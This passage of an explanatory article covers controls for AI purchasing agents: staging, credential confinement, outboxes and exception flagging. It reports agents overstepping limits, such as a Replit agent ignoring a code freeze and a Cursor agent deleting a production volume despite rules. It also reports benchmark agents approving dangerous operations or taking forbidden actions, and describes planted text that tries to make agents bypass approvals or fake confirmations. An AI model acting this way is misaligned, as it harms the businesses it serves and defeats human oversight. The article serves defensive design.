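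Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told users that the company had begun rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", The Stack reported. He also announced better rollback and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything, according to Fortune.

Replit's current documentation describes an arrangement close to the one the manufacturer needs. The agent cannot modify the production database, but it can read live data from a replica, a read-only copy that follows the original with a short delay. When a user publishes a new version of the app, changes to the database's structure reach production only after the user approves them.

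This design has two gaps for anyone borrowing it. First, the person who approves is usually the person who directed the agent, so the design separates the databases but not the duties. Second, the documented restriction covers the production database that Replit manages, but a user can also connect an app to an outside database and save the connection details in the project's settings, which the agent can check. The documentation doesn't say that the restriction extends to a database connected this way.

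The manufacturer can remove the agent's write access to production before the staging area is ready. The agent would keep reading stock levels and suggesting orders, and a buyer would type in the ones she agreed with. With 95 orders a day, that would be tedious, which is a good reason to keep this period short, but it is safer than leaving the write access in place until the project is finished.

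### Keeping the production credential from the agent

Something still has to write approved orders to production, so a credential that allows this must exist. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents changed this problem. When a programmer approved a change to shared code on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, she typically held the login that carried it out. With an agent, she may approve the change while the agent's own process holds the credential, so the agent can act whether or not she has approved.

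Bindschaedler and colleagues call the remedy credential confinement, which means that only the component that commits the change holds the credential. With confinement in place, an attacker who takes over the agent can block commits but cannot forge an approval. The researchers' design assumes confinement, and each company has to set it up itself. They tested the design on records of past decisions, so their results don't show how well confinement works against an agent that tries to get around it.

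Short-lived tokens that each permit a single kind of action limit the damage a credential can do. The manufacturer's agent might receive a token that lets it create draft orders for ten minutes. If Crane's token had permitted only domain changes, the agent could not have deleted anything with it, and if the token had expired after an hour, a forgotten copy in a file would have been useless.

How much work this method takes depends mostly on the systems that accept the tokens. Some can limit a token to one action. Others offer only broad roles, so the company has to build an intermediate service that accepts narrow requests. Long tasks also fail when a token expires partway through. The method doesn't catch a permitted action with the wrong content. For example, a token for creating one production order still works if the agent enters 400 boxes instead of 40. A short expiry time also doesn't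 help much if the agent can request a new token at any time.

Railway now steers agents towards a connection of this kind, with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and nothing stored on disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong.

Network rules work even when the agent has found a credential that nobody knew about, because they stop the agent from using it from its own machine. The manufacturer can configure the production system to accept writes only from the commit service's machine, and block the agent's machine from reaching production except through a read-only copy.

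Blocking traffic by address works only if production has its own address. It would not have protected PocketOS, because requests about staging and production went to the same Railway API. Many companies that rent their ERP system over the internet will have the same problem, or will depend on whatever restrictions the vendor offers. Someone also has to maintain the rules, and a mistake in them can disconnect the warehouse scanners. The rules also miss indirect routes to production, such as the supplier portal with its nightly import, a shared folder from which the ERP system loads files, or an email to a supplier if the agent can send one.

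Operating-system isolation restricts what the agent can read and run on its own machine. The agent runs under a separate user account, or in a container or virtual machine, with only the files its task requires and no access to employees' saved passwords. Partial isolation can omit the most important protection here, which is keeping credentials away from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network, but typically run commands where the agent can access the user's own credentials.

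Isolating the agent takes some setup and is quite inconvenient, because staff have to supply every file it turns out to need. They are tempted to share a whole folder instead, and an old token in that folder would defeat the isolation. Isolation also doesn't limit what the agent can do in the ERP system with its legitimate login.

The manufacturer's first step would be to cut the permissions of the agent's own account, because this takes almost no effort and no other method can make up for skipping it. The next would be to run the agent on a separate machine that holds no employee's files. A network rule is worth adding where the ERP system allows one, since it also covers anything the inventory missed. Narrow tokens are most useful for the commit service, which needs some production access but should have as little as possible.

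There is no settled standard yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from the US standards institute NIST, which was still collecting comments on the project after publishing it. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in four other countries issued joint guidance that lists privilege escalation, in which software gains more access than its owner intended, among the risks of agents.

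### Why an instruction to ask first is not a control

Telling the agent to ask before it commits anything failed when Lemkin tried it on Replit, though it would be much easier than changing the agent's access. He declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in the chat, with eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent kept changing code. On July 20, after recovering his data, he tried to freeze the code again and failed. He concluded that users of such tools could not enforce a freeze. SaaStr welcomed Replit's planning mode but doubted that it would enforce one either.

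Crane says his agent also had written rules, in both his project's instructions and Cursor's own, against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When he later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but the mistake it describes would defeat many such rules, because an instruction to ask before changing production has no effect if the agent mistakes the production volume for a staging one.

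An instruction is part of the model's input, and the model itself determines whether it applies to the next action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a test in which three models told to require explicit approval for dangerous operations still permitted 78.1% of them (349 of 447 decisions).

An agent might obey far more reliably than that in ordinary purchasing. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks for approval 99% of the time. Of its 2,000 orders a month, 20 would go out without approval. If those 20 were a random sample, 1.5% of them would be wrong, which is 0.3 a month, or about one wrong order every three months. The approver herself lets through more than that. A company might accept this risk if the agent's failures to ask really were random.

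The manufacturer's instruction to ask first will probably fail most often on bad orders, because the circumstances that produce a bad order can also make the agent skip the question. For example, someone can plant a line in a quotation that gives a false bank account and says the treasurer has already approved it. An agent that has mistaken the live system for a test copy will also get the order wrong and see no reason to ask.

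The instruction is still worth writing, because an agent told to submit drafts will waste less time on writes that the ERP system refuses, and a refused write then becomes a useful sign that something is wrong. But the manufacturer should also check what happens when the agent ignores the instruction, because if the order still goes to the supplier, there is no control in place.

Many agent tools also have permission prompts, which pause the agent until the user clicks to allow an action. A permission prompt is stronger than an instruction when software outside the model enforces the pause. AWS says that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. The user can therefore change the settings that the prompt depends on. The prompt also goes to the same engineer who gave the agent the task, so it doesn't separate the duties.

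## Building the staging area where the agent drafts

Once the manufacturer removes its agent's write access to production, the agent needs a staging area for its draft orders. A company can build one in five ways, which differ in where the draft is stored and what turns it into a live record.

| Design | What it stores | What commits a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft status in the ERP system | An order in the live order table, marked as a draft | A change of status |
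| Staging tables | Rows in separate tables, laid out like orders | An import job that creates live orders from the rows |
| Full copy of the system | A second set of all the company's records | A person or script repeating the change in production |
| Database branch | Only the data that differs from production | A merge, or repeating the change |
| Runtime that holds changes back | One task's changes and outgoing messages, across several systems | Release of the whole task after checks |

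### A draft status inside the ERP system

Many ERP systems already have a draft status, so this design takes the least work. In Microsoft's Supply Chain Management, an order can start as Draft, move to In review when someone submits it, and become Approved at the end of a workflow. According to Microsoft's *Approve and confirm purchase orders*, the order creates inventory transactions, which record the expected goods in the stock system, only when the order is Approved. The approver reads the draft on the screen she already uses, next to the live supplier and stock records.

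Microsoft calls this feature change management. It is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Use purchase order change management*. While it is off, every order is Approved as soon as anyone creates it, so an agent with permission to create orders would be committing them. An administrator can also let users turn it off for one supplier, or for a single order with a checkbox on the order creation form. If the agent's role allows it to change that checkbox, the agent can skip the approval.

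Orders that come from master planning, the software that calculates what the plant needs to buy, start as Approved regardless of the setting. An agent that can turn a planning suggestion into an order therefore has another way to bypass the queue.

SAP's ERP software lets users hold unfinished purchase orders and has separate approval rules, which SAP calls "release strategies". A held order is not waiting for approval. SAP's *Missing release strategy tab for PO on hold* notes that the approval tab disappears while an order is on hold. The Hold button disappears for orders based on certain requisitions from the sales module, according to SAP's *PO cannot be held / placed on hold when referencing SD generated PR*.

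Holding an order can weaken a later check. SAP's *PO with ref. to unreleased PR can be saved (after holding)* describes a case in which a user could save an order that referred to an unapproved requisition, but only by putting the order on hold first. A company that wants to use the hold function for staging should test it with every kind of order it places.

A draft status suits an agent that drafts one kind of record in one ERP system, as long as the agent's role can't approve or send anything. The agent still has a login that can write to the production system, so the company can't block the agent's machine from reaching that system over the network. The separation therefore depends entirely on the permissions being set correctly.

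Those permissions are worth asking vendors about. Causey writes that Oracle's payments agent stages each action for human review and, after approval, itself completes the transaction with the supplier or bank. If so, the agent presumably has access to the payment credentials, and a buyer should ask what prevents it from paying before approval.

### Staging tables and an import job

ERP systems also accept orders in bulk from other software. In Oracle's *Import Orders*, someone loads a file of orders into interface tables, which are separate from the live ones. A scheduled job then turns the rows into purchase orders. The agent can write the file without an ERP login, and the manufacturer's software can check every row before the job runs. This setup suits an agent that works in batches or runs outside the company's ERP network.

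The company chooses one of three Oracle approval settings, which determine what the import job does with the rows. "Do Not Approve" imports each order as Incomplete, so a person has to finish it. "Submit for Approval" sends each order into the approval process. "Bypass Approval" creates an open order immediately. Because the import itself then commits the order, the company needs its own approval step before the job runs.

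Oracle's import templates have a column for the approval action, according to *How can I bypass approvals when importing purchasing documents*. An agent that fills in the whole template could write "Bypass Approval" in that column and commit its own orders if the account that runs the job holds the bypass privilege, which Oracle includes in none of its predefined roles. The manufacturer should instead fill in the column with a program that the agent cannot edit. The same program should keep the job's item setting fixed, because one of the choices lets an import of orders create or update items, which changes master data.

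Some loading tools have no approval step. SAP's *Migrated Purchase Orders are not Going for Approval* says that orders loaded with one of its migration tools go out as Sent without approval, "as designed". The tool is for moving old orders that suppliers already have into a new system, but a developer in a hurry might use it to load an agent's drafts.

Staging tables can also fail between approval and import. Someone may edit an approved row, or the stock level may change. Zheng, Long and colleagues point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) that what an agent read while planning may no longer be true at commit time.

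### A full copy of the system

A full copy of the system is a good place to try out a new agent or a change of settings, because the agent can do anything there. For example, it can order 400 boxes of seals, record their arrival and approve the invoice, and a tester can then look up the stock and find 4,000 seals.

A copy of the production system is a poor place for daily drafting. If IT staff make the copy on Sunday night, it lacks about 380 of the manufacturer's orders by Friday morning, and the agent may order parts that are already on their way. Loading the copy back over production would erase everything production has recorded since Sunday, so someone has to repeat each approved change in the live system and may make a mistake.

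Copying more often would help, but each full copy duplicates all the data, and *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) says that repeated copying quickly becomes impractical. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can now make a lighter clone, but this requires a suitable file system, and everyone has to disconnect from the source database during cloning.

A copy also includes the live system's settings, as Replit's users found when a copied app kept the original's database address and password. If the mail server and the suppliers' addresses are copied unchanged, an order the agent sends from the copy will reach the real supplier. IT staff have to replace those settings after every copy, before the agent starts work.

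### A database branch that stores only the changes

A branch looks like a full copy of the parent database to the software that uses it, but it starts by pointing to the parent's data instead of duplicating it. Creating a branch therefore takes little time and storage, even when the parent is large. When the agent changes something, the database writes a new version of that piece of data for the branch alone. Deleting the branch discards all the agent's changes at once.

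Committing is harder. Of the systems Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt fully supports both merging a branch into its parent and listing the differences between the two. An approver needs that list to see exactly what the agent changed. Neon can do neither, so a company using it would have to record the agent's changes separately and repeat the approved ones in production.

With ERP records, a merge brings rows into the live tables without running the ERP program that normally writes them, so nothing ensures that an order's total, tax and expected stock agree. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the merge is not a well-formed transaction. It is safer to draft and review a change on the branch, then have the commit service enter it through the ERP system's own interface.

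In the speed tests, Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them, but Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system finished all five of the benchmark's workloads within two hours. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), which reports the same benchmark, concludes that today's branching databases do not support agents' workloads.

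That conclusion is about much heavier use than purchasing. One of the workloads has 1,000 workers simulating stock shortages at once, whereas the manufacturer's agent would need at most 95 branches a day, one for each order. Its needs could grow, because agents try things out more freely than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people. For most companies, though, the obstacle will be that branching requires control of the ERP system's database, which a company that rents its ERP system over the internet usually doesn't have.

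### Effects that leak out of staging

A draft is harmless only if nothing else reacts to it. ERP systems react to new records in many ways, some of which can start before anyone approves the draft.

The most visible leak is a message to the supplier, which an ERP system often produces automatically when an order reaches a certain status. SAP's *Held purchase orders not get outputs* records that held orders produce no messages, which is what a staging area needs. But SAP's *Purchase Order output messages are processed even if version is not completed* describes a case where the system processed messages for orders whose current version was unfinished. The system had recorded those orders as active when they should have been in process. The manufacturer can test for this by setting up a dummy supplier with an email address it controls, saving a draft of each kind and checking the mailbox for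 messages.

Drafts can also use up budget. Each company that uses Microsoft's ERP software defines its own formula for available funds, and Microsoft's *budget control overview configuration* says that this can include draft or unposted documents. Oracle's manual on purchase order holds describes software in which the ledgers that track commitments update only after someone releases the hold. A company may reasonably prefer either approach. If drafts don't count, two drafts for $9,600 can each fit within a department's remaining $12,000, even though together they exceed it. Counting drafts means that the manufacturer's agent reserves about $380,000 a day before anyone has approved a purchase.

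Whichever option the company chooses, a rejection should free the money, but it doesn't always. SAP's *Services PO's* lists rejected service orders that still consume budget. If the manufacturer's system had that fault for all its orders, the 22 or 23 wrong orders its approver rejects each month would tie up about $90,000 at the average order value. Departments would then run out of budget because of rejected orders.

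Drafts can also disrupt document numbering, which is harder to notice. If the system assigns an order number when the agent saves a draft, each rejected draft leaves a gap in the sequence, and an auditor may ask what happened to the missing order. If the agent drafts in a copy or branch of production, both continue the sequence from the same point, so production later gives the draft's number to another order. The simplest fix is to number drafts in a separate series and let the ERP system assign the real number at the commit.

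The hardest leaks to find are calls to connected systems. A nightly job may copy all orders to a planning tool without checking their status, and a carrier's booking service may reserve a truck when the agent was only trying to get a price. Even a request that changes no record can have an effect. If the agent requests a price for 4,000 seals on a supplier's website, the supplier learns that someone may want to buy that many.

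### Holding outgoing messages in an outbox

An outbox is a table of messages the agent has written but the company has not yet sent. When the agent calls its email tool, the tool saves the message in the table, and a separate program sends it after the commit. If the approver rejects the order, the program deletes the message. This works only if the agent has no other way to send email, so only the sending program should have the mail server's password.

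Software developers already use a version of this, the transactional outbox, for a different reason. They save the order and its message in a single database transaction, which either succeeds or fails as a whole, so a crash can't leave an order without its message. The sending program can still crash after sending an email but before marking it as sent. When it restarts, it will send the email again, and a supplier who doesn't notice the duplicate ships the goods twice. Developers therefore put a unique identifier on each message so that the receiving system can recognize a repeat. The order number can serve the same purpose for a supplier who reads orders by email.

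*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any tool an agent can call. The software sorts the effects of tool calls by whether they are reversible. It holds emails and transfers until the commit and tells the agent that the call is queued. It similarly delays changes to local files. It lets effects that it classes as reversible, such as a refundable hotel booking, happen at once and cancels them if the task fails.

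A test of Atomix used a real message receiver and 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task had failed or changed course. With no protection, all 500 were sent. Atomix sent none, while a system that only tried to undo effects afterward sent 400, because a sent email can't be recalled. When the researchers deliberately misclassified emails, Atomix sent 300. Every setup sent all 500 valid emails.

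The result for misclassified emails matters for purchasing because Atomix's standard classes treat database writes as reversible. An agent's order would appear in the production database immediately. Atomix would delete it if the task failed, but the warehouse or the supplier might already have acted on it. To use software like this for staging, the manufacturer would have to classify every write to the ERP system as an effect to hold.

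An outbox also delays tasks that depend on a reply. If the agent has to ask a supplier whether bearings are in stock before it can draft the order, the task stops while the question waits in the outbox. The company can split the task into two commits, one for the question and one for the order, or let the agent send a few fixed, non-binding questions without approval. The tool should also return a status showing that the message is waiting. If it returns "sent", the agent may tell the plant manager that the bearings are on order.

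### Holding back a whole task

Some errors don't show in any single action. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads a confidential quotation from one bearing supplier, summarizes the prices, saves a draft order and prepares an email asking a second supplier to beat the price. Each action looks routine, but together they would reveal one supplier's price to its competitor. Catching this requires reviewing the whole task before any part of it takes effect.

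In June, *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) described a research prototype that does this. The prototype sits where the agent's software sends out tool calls, and assigns each call to the current task. It gives every result an identifier and records which later actions draw on that result. In the bearing example, it would record a link from the email to the summary and, through the summary, to the quotation.

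Cordon applies file changes to a private version of the files for that task, which Chen and colleagues call shadow state. If the agent opens a file again, it gets its own changed version, while everyone else still gets the original. Cordon puts outgoing effects, such as the email, in an outbox, along with their destination and the links to earlier results.

Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the changed files, the waiting messages, the links and the agent's permissions together. If the company's policy forbids passing one supplier's prices to another, Cordon can detect a breach from the link from the quotation to the email, even if the email never repeats the quotation's wording. It then discards the file changes and cancels the email. If the task passes, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to do, moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. Any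 action that needs a person's approval stays in the outbox until someone approves it. After a crash, Cordon uses the list to decide whether to finish or undo the file changes. It doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

#### What the test found

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, such as leaking a secret through a summary and deleting many files during a cleanup. An agent without protection committed the harmful effect in all 45. The researchers also wrote adapters, small programs modeled on existing defenses such as sandboxes, rules for individual tools and output filters. The adapters stopped 14 before the commit, detected 5 afterward and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

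The gap between 14 and 45 probably overstates Cordon's advantage, because the same researchers designed the workflows, the adapters and Cordon, and the rules that define a violation are the ones Cordon enforces. The test shows that the mechanism works on the risks its designers had in mind, but it provides little evidence of how often Cordon would miss other risks. All the runs also used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

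The team measured how long the workflows took under different approval policies, counting the time spent waiting for approval.

| Policy | Average time per task | Compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 seconds | |
| Approve every request | 31.35 seconds | 22.7% longer |
| Approve some, reject others | 31.12 seconds | 21.8% longer |
| Reject risky requests | 23.64 seconds | 7.5% shorter |

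Rejection saves time because it cuts the task short. Chen and colleagues also report that Cordon makes tasks 24.6% to 27.9% faster, but those figures leave out the wait for approval, which is likely to be the largest delay in purchasing. An approver who spends two minutes on an order takes almost four times as long as the average task in the test.

In 15 trials of undoing a failed task, Cordon's median rollback took about 4 milliseconds and left no stray changes, and the agent could resume its work every time. Git, the tool programmers use to keep versions of their files, left a median of 73 differences when used with its ordinary restore and reset commands, and the agent could not resume in any trial. Adding a cleanup command removed the stray files and let the agent resume in 12 of the 15 trials. The trials used scripted failures involving files, so they don't show how well Cordon would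 undo work in an ERP system.

Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. If the agent uses an unsupported plugin or calls a service that changes records out of Cordon's view, Cordon can block or record the call, but it can't guarantee that it can undo the result. Cordon would also let through the order for 400 boxes of seals unless the manufacturer wrote a rule to stop it, because the order leaks no secret and deletes nothing.

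#### Agentic transactions

Researchers have begun to describe this approach in database terms. A database transaction has four properties, known as ACID. It happens completely or not at all (atomicity), it leaves the data valid (consistency), it doesn't interfere with other transactions (isolation), and its result survives a crash (durability). *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes the same four properties for an agent's task. It defines an agentic transaction as a bounded series of steps toward a task that commits only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system undoes the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

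They tested the idea on 104 data analysis tasks. With one model, their agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%. With a stronger model, the difference was smaller, 77.4% to 74.2%. In one group of tasks, letting failed steps affect the agent's later work lowered its score from 90.0% to 78.3%. This is some evidence that keeping discarded attempts out of the agent's files and memory improves its work as well as protecting production.

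However, their system decides by itself whether to commit. It checks for execution errors, prompts a language model to reflect on the result, and uses a small second model to estimate how well the evidence supports each decision. If the manufacturer adopted it unchanged, no person would have approved the order. Sun and colleagues also list stable execution across runs, safe coordination between agents, and recovery from failures among the open problems for general-purpose agents, so a company can't yet buy an agentic transaction as a finished product.

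### One order from draft to supplier

The manufacturer works mainly in one ERP system and sends only a few kinds of message, so it doesn't need a runtime like Cordon. It sets up a small staging database outside the ERP system, with an outbox, and the agent needs only read access to production. The ERP system uses Microsoft's statuses, and a workflow rule automatically approves orders that come from the commit service.

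One morning the agent drafts an order for 500 bearings at $19.20 each, or $9,600.

| Moment | In staging | In the ERP system | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00, agent saves the draft | Draft for 500 bearings, $9,600, and an unsent order email | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9:01, draft joins the queue | The same, awaiting approval | Nothing | Nothing |
| 11:00, approver agrees | The draft, with her name and the time | Nothing | Nothing |
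| 11:01, commit service writes the order | Draft marked as committed, email ready to send | An Approved order with an order number, and 500 bearings expected in stock | Nothing |
| 11:02, outbox sends the email | Email marked as sent | No change | An order for 500 bearings at $9,600 |
| Next day, supplier accepts | No change | A Confirmed order, a stored copy of what the company confirmed, and the cost assigned to accounts | The order and its own acceptance |

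If the manufacturer used the ERP system's draft status instead, the first two rows would show an order at Draft and then In review, with no bearings expected. The approver's agreement at 11:00 would itself change the order's status to Approved and add the bearings to the expected stock. The supplier would still see none of this, because the approval process isn't visible to the vendor, according to Microsoft's *Purchase order statuses and versions*.

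With the separate staging database, the approver can reject the order until 11:01 without leaving a record in production. For the next minute, the company can still cancel it internally. After the email is sent, canceling requires the supplier's agreement and a correction in the ERP system.

The commit service could crash just after it writes the order at 11:01. When it restarts, it finds an approved draft not marked as committed and might write a second order, bringing the total to $19,200. To prevent this, the service stores the draft's number in the ERP order and searches for that number before it writes anything.

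The commit service should also check the budget at 11:01, before it writes the order or releases the email. In the sequence Microsoft describes, confirming an order triggers the budget check, if the company has enabled it, and confirmation comes after the supplier has agreed. If the check fails at that point, the supplier has already accepted an order that the manufacturer can't confirm in its own system.

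A slow approver can also cause a duplicate order. If the draft is still in the queue when the nightly planning run starts, the ERP system has no record that 500 bearings may be coming and may suggest buying another 500. In Microsoft's system, an order made from that suggestion starts as Approved, so the duplicate can reach the supplier before the original does. The manufacturer can avoid this by clearing the queue before each planning run, or by giving the planning software a list of the drafts still waiting.

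## Flagging exceptions before approval

The approver at the hypothetical manufacturer receives about 95 drafts a day, one or two of them seriously wrong. Flagging sorts the drafts before she opens them, so that she can look more closely at those most likely to be wrong. An exception is a draft or document that breaks a rule or exceeds a tolerance, the amount by which a figure may differ from the expected one. AWS's *Agentic AI to manage ERP Exceptions* uses the word to mean the notification the ERP system generates when this happens.

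### What to flag

Suppose the manufacturer starts with these checks.

| Exception | What a rule compares | Outcome | Queue owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or quantity outside tolerance | The draft with the contract and the past year's orders | Hold | Purchasing manager |
| Unusually low price | The same records, with a lower limit | Hold | Purchasing manager |
| Possible duplicate order | Supplier, part and quantity with recent orders and waiting drafts | Hold | Purchasing manager |
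| Order, receipt and invoice disagree, or an invoice repeats | The documents line by line, and earlier invoices | Hold | Accounts payable |
| New supplier | The age of the supplier record and any paid invoices | Hold | Supplier clerk |
| Changed bank details | The old and new account numbers | Stop payments to that supplier | Supplier clerk |

If the plant has never bought more than 60 boxes of seals at once, a simple rule that flags any order over twice the previous maximum will hold an order for 400.

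Price tolerances need more care because the same percentage allows a much larger overcharge on an expensive item. A 5% tolerance allows $1.50 on a $30 box of paper and $10,000 on a $200,000 machine. The manufacturer could flag any price that exceeds the contract price by more than both 5% and $50, or by more than $1,000 regardless of percentage.

A price check with only an upper limit misses suspiciously cheap orders. Nanda asks whether an agent that finds a price 30% below last quarter's would flag it or treat it as a good deal. The price may be a good deal, or the agent may have confused the price of one item with the price of a box. The seals cost $100 a box, or $10 each, so an agent that enters $10 as the price of a box will draft the 40-box order at $400. The mistake shows up when the supplier bills $4,000. A low price can also be bait from a fake supplier, or a sign that the parts are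 used or counterfeit.

Many invoice mismatches are harmless. A missing goods receipt may only mean that the storekeeper hasn't entered the delivery yet. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a separate agent for missing-receipt exceptions in its catalog of business agents. This is sensible because the storekeeper can usually settle them without involving a buyer.

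### Fixed rules and the agent's judgment

A fixed rule is a comparison that a program makes the same way every time. The manufacturer runs its rules after the agent saves a draft, in a program that the agent can't edit. The program reads the contract price and order history directly from production. If it used figures the agent copied into the draft, a draft based on a misread contract would pass the check.

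Text planted in a PDF doesn't affect a rule that compares two numbers in the ERP system, but rules catch only problems that somebody thought to check for. An order for the usual number of bearings at the usual price passes every check in the table, even if the supplier has emailed to say it is discontinuing the part or the delivery date falls during the plant's summer shutdown. An agent that reads the email may notice that the part is being discontinued.

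The agent is much less useful for checking its own drafts, because whatever caused an error is likely to affect the check too. The manufacturer therefore lets the agent add flags but not remove flags raised by the rules.

Rules written into the agent's instructions are weaker than rules in a separate program. *TRACE* (2026) illustrates this with a $45,000 invoice. Company policy now requires procurement to review invoices over $25,000, but the agent's procedure still has the old threshold of $50,000. The agent looks up the supplier, whose record is marked for procurement review, and the purchase order shows procurement's approval as pending. The agent ignores both because its procedure doesn't mention them, and it treats the invoice as matched.

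A separate program could have checked the review field on every invoice, but it could also have contained the old $50,000 threshold. The company therefore needs to keep each threshold in one place, with a date and someone responsible for updating it.

The program also needs an instruction for missing records. If the plant has never bought a part before, there is no previous maximum to compare the order with. A carelessly written rule will let the order through, but it is safer to hold it.

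Agents also have some trouble when records are missing. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested six models on 27 office tasks in simulated companies. When the records showed that an action was not permitted, the models took it anyway in 3.5% of runs. When the researchers removed the deciding record, so that the models could not tell whether the action was permitted, the figure rose to 10.3%. Most of the increase came from four privacy tasks. Without them, the measured increase was 1.8 percentage points, and the true increase might be zero. Three of those four tasks depended on a complete running total. A monthly spending limit also depends on one, so the manufacturer should have a program add up the month's orders.

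### Pass, hold or stop

A draft without flags goes to ordinary approval. A flagged draft goes into a hold queue until the queue's owner releases, corrects or rejects it, and it stays there if nobody opens it.

The owner should be someone who can find out the answer and had no part in the draft. The purchasing manager can call the plant and ask whether it wants 4,000 seals. Accounts payable can ask the storekeeper what arrived. The supplier clerk owns bank account changes because the treasurer releases payments and could pay himself if he could also approve a new account.

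Unlike a hold, a stop also blocks related work until someone investigates. Nanda lists three signs that should trigger one automatically: an unusual frequency of orders, supplier records created from unverified sources, and invoices approved faster than the goods could have arrived. He wants a stop rather than an alert because an alert leaves the agent running. At the manufacturer, 200 drafts in a day might suspend the agent, and the finance controller would decide when to restart it. The limit has to be high, since a false stop during a busy restocking week delays every order in the plant.

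Vendors also offer agents to resolve exceptions. In AWS's example, the agent researches an unmatched invoice, finds the correct order number and presents it to a person, who approves it. The agent then posts the transaction, a step the manufacturer would leave to its commit service. AWS adds that agents can resolve many exceptions without a person by learning from past resolutions. Those records will include every price increase that a busy clerk approved without checking, so an agent trained on them may learn to approve such increases too.

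### Confirming a change of bank details

A thief may send a request to change a supplier's bank account, with their own contact details in it. Anyone who calls the phone number on the letterhead or replies to the email may then reach the thief, who will confirm the change.

When a request to change a supplier's bank account arrives, the supplier clerk should call the supplier on a number the company already had. She also needs to check when that number was last changed, because a thief may send a new phone number in March and a new bank account in May. The company holds payments to the supplier until she reaches it. If the request is genuine, the supplier gets its money a few days late.

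In some of the 17 payment-fraud tasks in Zhao and Lin's benchmark, the agent has to establish whether anyone confirmed the payee through the channel on file. In some versions, the requester supplies all the evidence, such as a number in a letter, a screenshot or a forwarded email, and the company's own records contain no confirmation.

The researchers based some of their tasks on real cases. In *SJ Computers v. Travelers*, from 2021, a call to verify the request went unanswered and the payment went ahead anyway, so an unanswered call has to count as no confirmation. Another case is the fraud at Arup's Hong Kong office, which involved a deepfake video conference, so seeing a familiar face on a call that the requester arranged doesn't confirm a request either.

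The clerk, not the agent, should record the result of the call, so that text planted in the request can't cause the agent to fill in the "confirmed by phone" field.

### How many flags are right

Suppose the manufacturer's checks flag 24 of the month's 30 wrong orders and, by mistake, 5% of the 1,970 correct ones. That makes about 123 flags, or six a day. The checks catch 80% of the errors, but only about one in five flagged orders is wrong, because correct orders outnumber wrong ones by more than 65 to 1. The other six wrong orders go through ordinary approval unflagged, along with almost 1,900 correct ones.

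A tighter tolerance catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The figures for the other two settings below are also invented.

| Tolerance | Wrong orders flagged | Correct orders flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right | Wrong orders unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 18 | 20 (1%) | 38 | 48% | 12 |
| As above | 24 | 99 (5%) | 123 | 20% | 6 |
| Tighter | 27 | 236 (12%) | 263 | 10% | 3 |

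The best setting depends on what happens to flagged orders. Suppose closer review of flagged orders misses 10% of the wrong ones, and ordinary approval still misses 25%. Without flags, 7.5 wrong orders a month reach suppliers. The looser setting reduces this to 4.8, the middle one to 3.9 and the tighter one to about 3.5.

If each closer review takes an extra ten minutes at $45 an hour, the looser setting costs about $105 for each wrong order it prevents. The middle setting costs about $700 for each additional wrong order prevented, and going from the middle to the tighter setting costs about $2,350 for each one beyond that. With an average order worth $4,000, the middle setting is probably worthwhile, but the tighter one is doubtful.

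The wrong orders that the rules don't flag may also be the hardest for a person to spot, since they look normal. If the approver missed half of them instead of a quarter, moving to the tighter setting would cost about $880 per wrong order prevented, which is easier to justify.

The manufacturer doesn't have to tighten every check at once. Suppliers seldom change banks, so flagging every change would add little to the queue, whereas flagging every small price difference would fill it. Exact comparisons also tend to raise fewer false alarms than tolerances. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), a program compared customers' statements with internal records and found six discrepancies in payment amounts, due dates and balances. Auditors confirmed all six, but they reviewed only what the program had flagged, so their review doesn't show what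 it missed.

### Agents that recognize a problem and carry on

An agent can recognize a problem and still go ahead. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate software as a person does, by reading the screen and clicking. In each of its 600 scenarios, the agent reads a request in an email, fills in a form on a booking site, confirms it and replies. In the harmful version of each, two harmless-looking facts on different pages together make the booking a bad idea. For example, an email says Mei Lin is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, but the spa's page lists the hot tub she is booked for at 40°C.

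Each scenario has a matched safe version, in which the tub is at 32°C. In another version, the user states the conflict in one sentence of the instructions. The researchers took the outcomes from the booking site's log, so they did not need a model to judge them.

| Models | Made the harmful booking, facts only on screen | Made it after the user stated the conflict | Completed the safe booking |
|---|---|---|---|
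| DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi (10 setups) | 17.5–91.6% | 1.1–22.0% | 91.8–99.6% |
| Claude and GPT (5 setups) | 0–3.6% | 0% | 24.2–83.6% |

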